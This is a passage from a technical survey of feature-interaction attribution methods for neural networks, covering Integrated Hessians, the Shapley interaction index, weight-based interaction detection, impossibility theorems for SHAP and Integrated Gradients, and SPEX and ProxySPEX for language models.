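The function XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, so its output is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives both features a score of zero at both points. At (0, 0), the input is the baseline, so there is no change in output to explain. At (1, 1), either feature alone would raise the output, but together they cancel. Any method whose scores sum to the change in output, and which treats interchangeable features equally, must give the same zeros, so Shapley values fail in the same way. Leave-one-out, by contrast, gives each feature a score of −1 at (1, 1).

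Janizek and colleagues trained a network on XOR and computed its Integrated Hessians. All four entries were zero at (0, 0). At (1, 1), the main effects were 5.48 each and the off-diagonal entries were −5.48 each. The matrix shows both the separate positive effects and the negative interaction that cancels them. The Hessian at the input would have been zero, because this network's output is flat around all four input combinations.

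The polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ matches XOR on the four input combinations and gives the same pattern, with main effects of 1/2 each and off-diagonal entries of −1/2 each.

The product $f = x_1 x_2$ shows a weakness. The first application of Integrated Gradients gives each feature $x_1x_2/2$. The second splits each of these scores equally between the two features again. At (1, 1), the matrix is therefore

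$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Half of the output appears as main effects, although neither feature can raise the output without the other. A feature that interacts with nothing gets its full score on the diagonal, but a feature can also have a diagonal entry above zero without having an effect of its own. Here $x_1$ has a diagonal entry of 1/4, even though $x_1$ alone contributes 0.

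### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens proposed in game theory in 1999, is based on the four-term subtraction used earlier for pairs of words. It averages that subtraction over every set $S$ of other features that could be present:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

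With two features, $S$ is always empty and the index is just the subtraction. The table compares the index with Integrated Hessians at (1, 1), using a zero baseline. The ReLU row gives the values that Integrated Hessians approaches as $\beta$ grows.

| Function | Integrated Hessians, each main effect | Integrated Hessians, each off-diagonal entry | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
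| x₁x₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ (XOR) | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give every feature in the first four rows a score of 1/2, but both interaction measures distinguish the average from the functions with interactions. The product and the ReLU function have the same outputs for every combination of zeros and ones, so the index gives them the same value. Integrated Hessians gives them different values because it also depends on how the function behaves between those combinations. The index suits words better, since a halfway point between a word's embedding and zero may not correspond to any text. For continuous features such as temperature, the intermediate values are meaningful.

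The index satisfies rules that define larger interactions in terms of smaller ones, but it doesn't satisfy completeness. For "not bad", the words' Shapley values of 1.25 and −0.25 already add up to the full score of 1, before the interaction of 3.5 is included. Janizek and colleagues consider the choice between completeness and these rules subjective.

The main obstacle to computing the exact index is the number of model runs. It needs the model's output for every subset of features, which takes about a million runs for 20 features and about 10¹⁵ for 50. It also requires a decision about how to represent an absent feature, just as Integrated Hessians requires a baseline.

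### Reading interactions from the weights

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, avoided running the network on altered inputs at all. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, starts from the fact that two features can interact only if both feed into a common hidden unit. It looks for such units in the first hidden layer. The strength of a pair is

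$$\omega_{ij} = \sum_s z_s \min(|W_{si}|, |W_{sj}|)$$

where $W_{si}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to hidden unit $s$, and $z_s$ is an upper bound on the unit's influence on the output. The bound comes from multiplying together the absolute values of the later layers' weights. If a unit has weights of 2, −0.5 and 0 for three features and an influence of 3, it adds 1.5 to the strength of the first pair and nothing to the other two. Tsang and colleagues chose the minimum because it worked best among six kinds of average.

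They tested it on ten formulas with ten features each and measured AUC, the chance that a pair that interacts gets a higher strength than a pair that doesn't. Its average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, a method based on regression trees that took orders of magnitude longer. On California house prices, the strongest interaction it found was between longitude and latitude, as expected.

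Tsang and colleagues also gave each feature its own small side network to keep the features' separate effects from looking like interactions. This generally helped, but on one formula it reduced the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70. That formula contained $\sqrt{x_8^2 + x_9^2 + x_{10}^2}$, which the side networks could approximate with a separate curve for each feature.

Because the method reads the weights, networks that compute the same function can get different answers. Two ways of computing $x_1 + x_2$ are

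$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(-x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

The features don't interact in either network, but Neural Interaction Detection gives the pair a strength of 2 in the first, where both features enter the same units, and 0 in the second. It also misses interactions that first arise in a later layer. For example, x₁ and x₂ interact in ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1), but their strength is 0 because they enter separate first-layer units.

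Tsang and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero and probably makes such cases less common. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) lists other limitations. The interaction strengths aren't comparable between networks, and there is no test of whether one is statistically significant. The method also gives one ranking for the whole model, so it can't explain a single prediction, and it applies only to plain feedforward networks. It is best suited to finding candidate pairs in tabular data for an analyst to check by other means.

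### Synthetic tests and running times

Janizek and colleagues compared these methods on artificial data where they knew the interactions. Each label was a weighted sum of 20 pairwise terms, drawn from the 45 possible pairs of ten features. The terms were of five kinds, including products, maxima and the cosine of a sum. They trained a network that learned the labels almost perfectly, then used each method to rank the network's interactions. Following each ranking from the top, they multiplied one term after another in the labels by random noise and retrained the network each time. The error rises faster with a better ranking, because the largest terms come first.

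Integrated Hessians did better than Neural Interaction Detection and the plain Hessian on all five kinds of term, and about as well as the Shapley interaction index. This is good evidence that it can rank pairs when the labels contain only pairwise interactions. Because the labels included no larger interactions and no separate effects of individual features, the test gives little evidence of how well the method distinguishes pairwise interactions from either.

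A second test, in the 2020 version of the paper, directly compared the estimates with the true terms. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the estimates rank the terms in exactly the right order.

| Method | Products, each input | Products, whole dataset | Minima and maxima, each input | Minima and maxima, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 | 1.000 |
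| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 | 1.000 |
| Hessian at the input | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 | 1.000 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | n/a | 0.855 | n/a | 0.878 |

The Hessian fails on individual products because its entry for a term like $10x_1x_2$ is 10 for every input, while the term itself can be positive or negative.

The low correlations for minima and maxima are more worrying, since even the best methods ordered the interactions poorly for individual inputs. Part of the reason is probably how the test defines the true interaction. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (2, 1), the test counts the whole term, 2, as interaction. The four-term subtraction with a zero baseline gives 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1. Integrated Hessians gives 0 for the exact maximum, because $x_1$ is the larger feature all the way from the baseline to the input. A user would need to know which of these three quantities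 a method computes before trusting its numbers.

Janizek and colleagues also timed the methods on 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network. With 500 features, sampling the Shapley interaction index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples. Several other methods need at least one run of the network for each of the 250,000 entries in the matrix of interactions. Integrated Hessians was slower than these methods with few features but faster with many, because a graphics processor can compute the entries of a Hessian in parallel.

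### Sentences and drug combinations

Janizek and colleagues used Integrated Hessians to compare sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad", and showed that DistilBERT had learned the negation and the convolutional network had not. The interaction values were also much larger for DistilBERT, where the colour scale runs from −0.4 to 0.4, than for the convolutional network, where it runs from −0.0015 to 0.0015. If the two outputs are on similar scales, the words contributed almost independently to the convolutional network's output. DistilBERT was also more accurate overall, at 91% compared with 82%. Janizek and colleagues attribute the difference to its pre-training and more expressive architecture, but the comparison changes both at once, so it can't show which mattered.

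Some interactions come from a saturated output rather than from grammar. DistilBERT's confidence that the text was negative was 0.9981 for "a bad movie" and only slightly higher, 0.9984, for "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". The adjectives therefore had positive interactions with one another, even though they all express negative sentiment.

Archipelago, a system Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2020, detects interacting features and then scores each group as a whole. It would give the toy phrase "not bad" its sentiment score of +1 rather than the interaction of 3.5.

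The clearest practical use was in medicine, where Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, using 12,362 measurements. Integrated Gradients ranked the drug venetoclax as the most important feature, but the drug's score varied widely between samples. Integrated Hessians traced some of this variation to a negative interaction with another drug, artemisinin, and separate data confirmed that the two drugs interact this way. The check was necessary because an interaction in a model can reflect a quirk of its training data rather than biology.

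### Three or more features

A pairwise matrix can mislead when three features act together. For the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), Integrated Hessians assigns 1/9 to all nine entries, although no pair has any effect without the third feature.

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, extended the method to groups of any size. They treat Integrated Gradients as an operator $A_i$, which turns a function into the score of feature $i$. Applying it once gives Integrated Gradients, twice gives Integrated Hessians, and three times gives

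$$a_{ijk}(x) = A_iA_jA_k f(x)$$

Summing the scores over one index gives the scores of the next lower order, and summing over all indices gives the change in output. If the model is a sum of functions that each take a single feature, every score with two different indices is zero.

They tested this on 500 noisy samples from the formula

$$f = 3x_1x_2x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + x_5x_6 + x_6x_7x_8$$

A Gaussian process, a flexible regression model, learned the function, and the third-order scores correctly identified which features acted together. In a model of house prices in Taipei, the second-order scores showed interactions among distance to the metro, number of nearby shops and latitude. Nobody knows the true interactions in that data, so this example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

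Higher orders partly correct the false main effects. In $x_1x_2$, main effects receive half of the output at the second order, a quarter at the third and an eighth at the fourth. But each higher order divides the larger interactions among more entries. For $x_1x_2x_3$, only 6 of the 27 third-order entries involve all three features, so they hold 22% of the output. Entries such as $a_{112}$ and $a_{122}$ are also hard to interpret separately, so Butler and colleagues suggest adding them together for display.

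The number of scores also grows quickly. An input with 500 features has 125 million third-order scores, and computing each one requires averaging third derivatives over many points. For language models, later methods such as SPEX instead search for a small number of strong interactions.

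## Proofs of what additive explanations cannot tell, 2020–2024

Experiments can show that a heatmap misrepresents a particular network, but not whether a better additive method would avoid the problem. From 2020, several groups tried to settle this question with proofs. The strongest result is that if we know only that a model belongs to a sufficiently flexible class, we can't determine from SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores whether slightly increasing a feature raises or lowers the output.

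### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME fits its linear model to randomly perturbed copies of the input, so its coefficients vary from run to run. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated the values these coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. They studied the version for tabular data, which divides each feature's range into bins, four by default. The linear model receives only a one or a zero for each feature, with one meaning that the copy falls in the same bin as the original input. A bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly a copy's weight in the fit falls with its distance from the input.

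Suppose the model is itself linear, with a weight of $a_j$ on feature $j$, and the copies come from a normal distribution. Their formula is then equivalent to

$$\beta_j = a_j\,(m_{in} - m_{out})$$

where $m_{in}$ is the weighted average of feature $j$ over the copies inside the input's bin, and $m_{out}$ is the average over the copies outside it. A feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. For the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight unused features, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and roughly zero for the rest. It found the right two features, but made one look almost three times as important as the other.

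If the two averages are equal, the coefficient is zero however large $a_j$ is. This happened to the second feature when Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53. A feature with a weight of 10 that follows a standard normal distribution gives another example. If its value at the input is 0.5, its bin runs from 0 to 0.67, and the coefficient is 1.3 at a bandwidth of 1, zero at about 0.70, and −1.1 at 0.5. The negative coefficient is correct as a regression result, because the copies outside the bin have a higher weighted average than those inside. But someone who read it as the effect of raising the feature would get the direction wrong. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled rule for choosing the bandwidth.

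*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extended the analysis to the default software and to some nonlinear models. The default explanation depends only on which bins the input falls in, so it stays the same until a feature crosses a bin boundary, when it can change completely. Coefficients can still cancel at some bandwidths, and explanations of decision trees can contain misleading artefacts. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that if the model is smooth, the coefficient of an image patch is similar to the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients scores.

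### Eight methods as linear fits

That resemblance is part of a wider pattern. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the network $f$ on altered copies of an input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is the random alteration, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$, in either outputs or gradients. The methods differ only in their choice of $\xi$ and $\ell$.

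| Method | Altered copies | The fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | gradients |
| C-LIME, a variant for continuous features | Gaussian noise | outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | input multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient times input | input multiplied by a number close to 1 | gradients |
| LIME | features switched off at random, weighted by closeness | outputs |
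| KernelSHAP, the regression for Shapley values | features switched off at random, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Leave-one-out | one feature selected at a time | outputs |

Explanations can differ because they describe different changes to the input. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, the gradient is 2, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives an average slope of 1. Raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the output by 0.21, where the gradient predicts a rise of 0.2 and the average slope predicts 0.1. Lowering $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 1, as the average slope predicts, while the gradient predicts a fall of 2.

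Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem generalises this example. Even the best linear model has some worst-case error over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least that large. For $x^2$ between 0 and 1, the best straight line is $x - 1/8$, which is off by 1/8 at 0, 1/2 and 1, so every linear explanation is off by at least 1/8 somewhere. The proof picks a neighbourhood containing a point where the error is this large, which may be far from the input being explained. The theorem therefore does not rule out a good explanation of a neighbourhood chosen in advance.

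Han and colleagues tested the methods on a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and judged a method better if the prediction changed less. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark that uses only one kind of alteration will therefore favour the methods built on the same kind.

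For continuous data, they recommend methods that return the weights of a linear model exactly. The gradient and SmoothGrad do this, but Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For $f = 3x$ at $x = -2$, the gradient is 3 and the Integrated Gradients score is −6.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can tell from an attribution how the output would change if one feature moved by at most $\delta$. They studied changes close to the input, where users might most expect an explanation to hold.

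Their theorem covers methods with two properties. One is completeness, which Integrated Gradients was designed to satisfy. For a method $\Phi$, with a baseline that can be a whole distribution $\mu$ of inputs, it requires

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

The other property is linearity. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, the score of feature $j$ must be the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions.

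Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user has to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising near $x$" and "falling near $x$", from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the rising model on which the user's rule does worst, and sensitivity is the same for falling models. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "falling" with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores, the theorem gives

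$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

so no rule can guarantee more than random guessing does.

The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of $x$, and that the class of models includes functions that behave in either way near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

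The proof uses a function that depends on only one feature. Linearity reduces the problem to one dimension, and completeness then fixes the score at $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Bilodeau and colleagues can give the score any value without changing $f$ near $x$, because changing $f$ elsewhere shifts $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.

The table shows four functions, with an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and a neighbourhood from 0.8 to 1.2. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give the score $f(1) - f(0)$.

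| Function | x up to 0.8 | x from 0.8 | Score | Effect of raising x from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | +0.1 |
| B | 1.5x | 2 − x | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | 1.25x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 − 0.25x | x | 0 | +0.1 |

A and B have the same score, so any rule outputs "falling" with the same probability $r$ for both. It is correct for A with probability $1 - r$ and for B with probability $r$, so its specificity and sensitivity can't sum to more than 1.

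For function D, the feature's score is zero even though the output responds to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That inference isn't safe without knowing more about the model.

These functions have only one feature, so they contain no interactions. Their scores are misleading because the feature's effect varies across its range, and computing pairwise interactions doesn't correct this. Integrated Hessians also satisfies completeness, so its single entry would be 1 for A, B and C.

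The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. The gradient at 1 is 1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C and 1 for D, which is correct in every case.

### How often the scores mislead

A worst-case theorem needs only one bad pair of functions, and such pairs might be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They show that, for certain baselines with an average of 0, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models. For example, with $n = 2$ and a baseline equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the score is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time.

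They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test inputs, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's response. They then checked whether attributions could predict whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

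The first of these tests probably makes the scores look less informative than they are. It assumes that a higher score is evidence that raising the feature will raise the output, an assumption that can fail even for a linear model. In the example with $f = 3x$ at $x = -2$, the score is −6 although the output rises with $x$. Dividing the score by the feature's difference from the baseline would recover the slope of 3. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their test because other researchers had used the scores this way, so it is reasonable evidence about that practice. The same problem may help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, since no feature can be below its minimum.

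### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters near $x$, for example, a user can try random values of it within the neighbourhood and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output either stays the same or changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the neighbourhood, and its slope never exceeds $L$. With $n$ random values, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

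$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Each trial has a 40% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 in the output when the neighbourhood is 0.05 and the maximum slope is 1, so five trials detect it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. With ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. At the same rate, 20 features would need about 200 million. Direct querying is therefore practical for a question about a few features, but it doesn't replace a heatmap for someone who has no specific question yet.

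### What would make attributions informative

The impossibility theorem assumes that the user knows only that the model belongs to a broad class. A limit on the slope isn't enough to change the result, as function B shows with slopes no steeper than 1.5, but a limit on curvature can be enough. Suppose the slope of a one-feature function can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of $x$. If the score is 1 over a distance of 1, the slope at the input is at least $1 - \beta/2$, so the function must be rising there if $\beta$ is below 2. Function B breaks every such limit because its slope jumps from 1.5 to −1 at 0.8.

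The gradient needs a similar limit. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood of the input, but the size of that neighbourhood depends on the function. A flat function and one with a narrow spike just beside the input can have the same gradient at the input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if the functions consistent with it are less able to fit random labels than the functions consistent with the prediction alone. By this definition, the gradient is uninformative about a function known only to be differentiable, because the function can take almost any values a short distance from the input. It becomes informative if both the gradient and its rate of change have known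 limits.

For example, if the gradient is 2 and can change by at most 1 per unit, moving the input by 0.1 raises the output by between 0.195 and 0.205. If the gradient can change by 100 per unit, the output could fall by as much as 0.3 or rise by as much as 0.7. ReLU networks have no such limit, because their gradients jump at the creases. The SoftPlus copies that Dombrowski and colleagues recommended do have limited curvature, but any guarantee applies to the copy rather than the original network.

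SHAP uses outputs from a much larger region than the gradient does, but Günther and colleagues found that it is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The same holds for sums of deep trees that each use a single feature, even though SHAP then recovers each feature's contribution to the prediction exactly. The contributions at one input reveal too little about the trees' outputs at other inputs. SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth has a known limit.

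A developer could also add information to the explanation by reporting the gradient together with a radius within which it is guaranteed to change only slowly. Günther and colleagues prove that this is informative for any differentiable function with a known limit on its gradient, even without a limit on curvature elsewhere. They doubt that current explanations of single predictions could satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. But they count an explanation as informative if it causes any reduction in the ability to fit random labels, so an explanation can meet this definition and still be of little use to the person who receives it. Their results cover only tabular data.

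*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the features are strongly correlated. If two features are near duplicates, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run an equally good model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model then changes between runs. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. Limiting curvature would not help, because the conflict arises even if both models are linear.

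## Interactions in language models, 2023–2026

A language model's input can contain hundreds of words, and the number of groups that could interact grows much faster than the number of words. A 300-word review has 44,850 pairs, about 4.5 million triples and about 20 billion groups of five. Methods that score every group, such as the Shapley interaction index, become impractical beyond about 20 words. Newer methods assume that only a few groups matter much and search for those. Other researchers study interactions among a model's internal components, again using gradients to approximate the results of experiments with less computation.

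### Splitting the output into groups of words

For a text of $n$ words, there are $2^n$ ways to choose which words to keep and which to mask. Let $f(S)$ be the model's output when only the words in the set $S$ remain. For a classifier this can be a logit. For a model that writes an answer, it can be a measure of how likely the model still is to write its original answer. The Fourier expansion expresses $f$ as a sum with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every group of words $T$:

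$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, f(S)$$

The sum adds $F(T)$ if the text keeps an even number of the group's words and subtracts it if it keeps an odd number. The coefficient $F(T)$ can be positive or negative. For a pair of words, it is a quarter of their average interaction over every way of keeping or masking the other words.

The toy scores for "not bad" give coefficients of −0.375 for the empty group, −0.625 for "not", 0.125 for "bad" and 0.875 for the pair. When the text keeps both words, the two single-word terms change sign, so the phrase's score is −0.375 + 0.625 − 0.125 + 0.875 = 1.

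An explanation that keeps only some of these terms gives an approximation $\hat f$. Its faithfulness is the share of the variation in the output that it predicts, where $\bar f$ is the average output:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(\hat f(S) - f(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(f(S) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

The terms are uncorrelated over all the masks, so each contributes to the variation in proportion to its squared coefficient. An additive explanation of "not bad" can use only the single-word terms, which account for 0.41 of the total 1.17. Its R² is therefore at most 0.35, the value found earlier for the equally weighted linear fit.

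### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, recover the large coefficients without listing every group. Their method treats the search as decoding a message sent over a noisy channel:

1. Mask the text in patterns that sort all the coefficients into 256 buckets, and calculate the total of each bucket from the model's outputs. If only a few coefficients are large, many buckets contain just one of them.
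2. Repeat the measurements with some words switched, so that masked words become visible and visible words become masked. A coefficient changes sign if the switched words include an odd number of words from its group.
3. Use the pattern of sign changes to work out which group the coefficient belongs to.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the buckets that hold several large ones, and try those buckets again.

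Suppose a bucket contains only the coefficient for "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress". Switching either word changes the coefficient's sign, but switching both, or only "acting", does not. Switching one word at a time would take one test per word. SPEX instead uses an error-correcting code to choose combinations of words to switch, so the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, and the method can tolerate some wrong signs. With three ways of sorting the coefficients into buckets, a text of 1,000 words needs roughly 38,000 runs of the model.

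Kang and colleagues tested their method on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, using DistilBERT and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For long inputs, it predicted the output on randomly masked text up to 20% better than additive methods. In HotpotQA, one of the question-answering datasets, people labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. In one 128-sentence example, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three labelled sentences.

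Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which together suggest the original puzzle. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may have overfitted to that puzzle. The interaction fits this explanation, but a better test would be to describe the same situation without the familiar words and see whether the model answers correctly more often.

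### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation is a lot for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number by using a second pattern in the coefficients: when a group of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Their method has four steps:

1. Mask random sets of words, run the language model on each masked text and record the output.
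2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest.
4. Refit those coefficients to the recorded outputs if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

A decision tree can represent an interaction because it can test for one word and then test for another on only one of the branches. In the third step, each test combines the results $v_L$ and $v_R$ of its two branches. Half their sum applies whether or not the tested word is present, and half their difference goes to the groups that include the word. For "not bad", suppose the tree tests for "not" first and then for "bad". Where "not" is absent, the output is 0 without "bad" and −2 with it, so the coefficient of "bad" is (0 − (−2))/2 = 1. Where "not" is present, the outputs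 are −0.5 and 1, so the coefficient is −0.75. Half the sum of these two coefficients is 0.125, the overall coefficient of "bad", and half their difference is 0.875, the coefficient of the pair.

The fitting algorithm builds each tree greedily, selecting the split that most improves the fit at each step. It therefore finds a pair easily when at least one of the words has an average effect of its own. If the output depends only on whether exactly one of two words is present, splitting on either word alone does little to improve the fit, so the trees can miss the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees did poorly in a simulation with groups of five and no smaller groups.

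They tested ProxySPEX on four datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Model | Features per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | DistilBERT | 256–512 |
| HotpotQA, questions about several articles | sentences | Llama | 64–128 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | words | Llama | 256–512 |
| MS-COCO, captioned photographs | image patches and words | CLIP | 60–85 |

CLIP measures how well a caption matches an image. The main text of *ProxySPEX* describes the Llama models as having 8 billion parameters, but its appendix names a 3-billion-parameter version.

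On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than Lasso, the additive comparison method. Lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew, which suggests that it was limited by its additive form rather than by a lack of data. On the film reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the model runs, but it was only about three times faster with DistilBERT and five times faster with CLIP. The experiments still required a lot of computation, using between about 5,000 and 20,000 masks for a 300-word text.

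About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set from the trees. Butler and colleagues also tested whether groups of words with large coefficients contain smaller groups that also have large coefficients. They took the $k$ largest coefficients from 20 examples of each task and removed one word at a time from each group. On average, more than 80% of the resulting subgroups were also among the $k$ largest. Both results come from DistilBERT and CLIP, so they are only indirect evidence about large generative models.

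The subset rate also includes some easy cases. A single word's only subgroup is the empty group, whose coefficient is likely to be among the largest. A stricter count, which requires every subgroup of a group to be present, fell somewhat as $k$ increased but stayed high.

### How much an additive explanation keeps

If the gains of 15% to 25% are relative increases in R², the additive fit explained 80% to 87% of the variation that ProxySPEX explained. An additive explanation therefore keeps most of ProxySPEX's ability to predict how a model responds to randomly masked text. ProxySPEX is not perfectly faithful either, so the additive fit's share of the total variation could be lower.

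But a high R² doesn't show that a model treats words independently, because an additive fit can predict well even when no word has an effect on its own. If the output is 1 when two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise, the best additive fit still has an R² of 0.67. When words are masked at random, masking either of the two lowers the output on average, and the fit assigns that average effect to each word. The R² falls to 0.43 for a combination of three words and to 0.16 for five.

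The subset rate needs the same caution. If an output requires three words together, the Fourier coefficients of all eight groups, from the empty group to the full triple, have size 1/8. The subset rate is then 100%, although no single word or pair has any effect without the rest. So a high rate means that the words in an important group tend to have average effects that an additive method could detect, not that the smaller groups work on their own.

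This helps explain why additive methods often find the right words but estimate their joint effect poorly. Butler and colleagues also used each explanation to choose the words or other features whose removal should change the output most. Removing the sets chosen by ProxySPEX, which accounts for interactions, changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by additive methods.

The comparison also favors additive explanations because Lasso fits its scores to predict masked outputs. SHAP's scores did much worse in Kang and colleagues' tests, with R² values below zero, which means they predicted the outputs less accurately than the average would. The same happens in the "not bad" example, where SHAP's errors of 1.75 on the single words give an R² of −0.31, compared with 0.35 for the best additive fit.

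An average over random masks can also hide the interaction a reader cares about. The test masks remove about half the words, and many words in a 300-word review affect the score. So one negated phrase may contribute little to the total variation even if it reverses the meaning of the sentence the reader is checking.

All these numbers depend on what replaces a masked word. SPEX and ProxySPEX mostly insert a placeholder, which keeps the other words in their positions. In "Her acting never fails to impress", replacing "never" with a placeholder changed the model's prediction from positive to negative. Deleting "never" would leave an ordinary negative sentence, "Her acting fails to impress", but the version with the placeholder is ambiguous to a person. An interaction measured with placeholders may partly reflect the model's response to the placeholders themselves, particularly in a generative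 model that rarely receives prompts with half their words missing.

### The metagame

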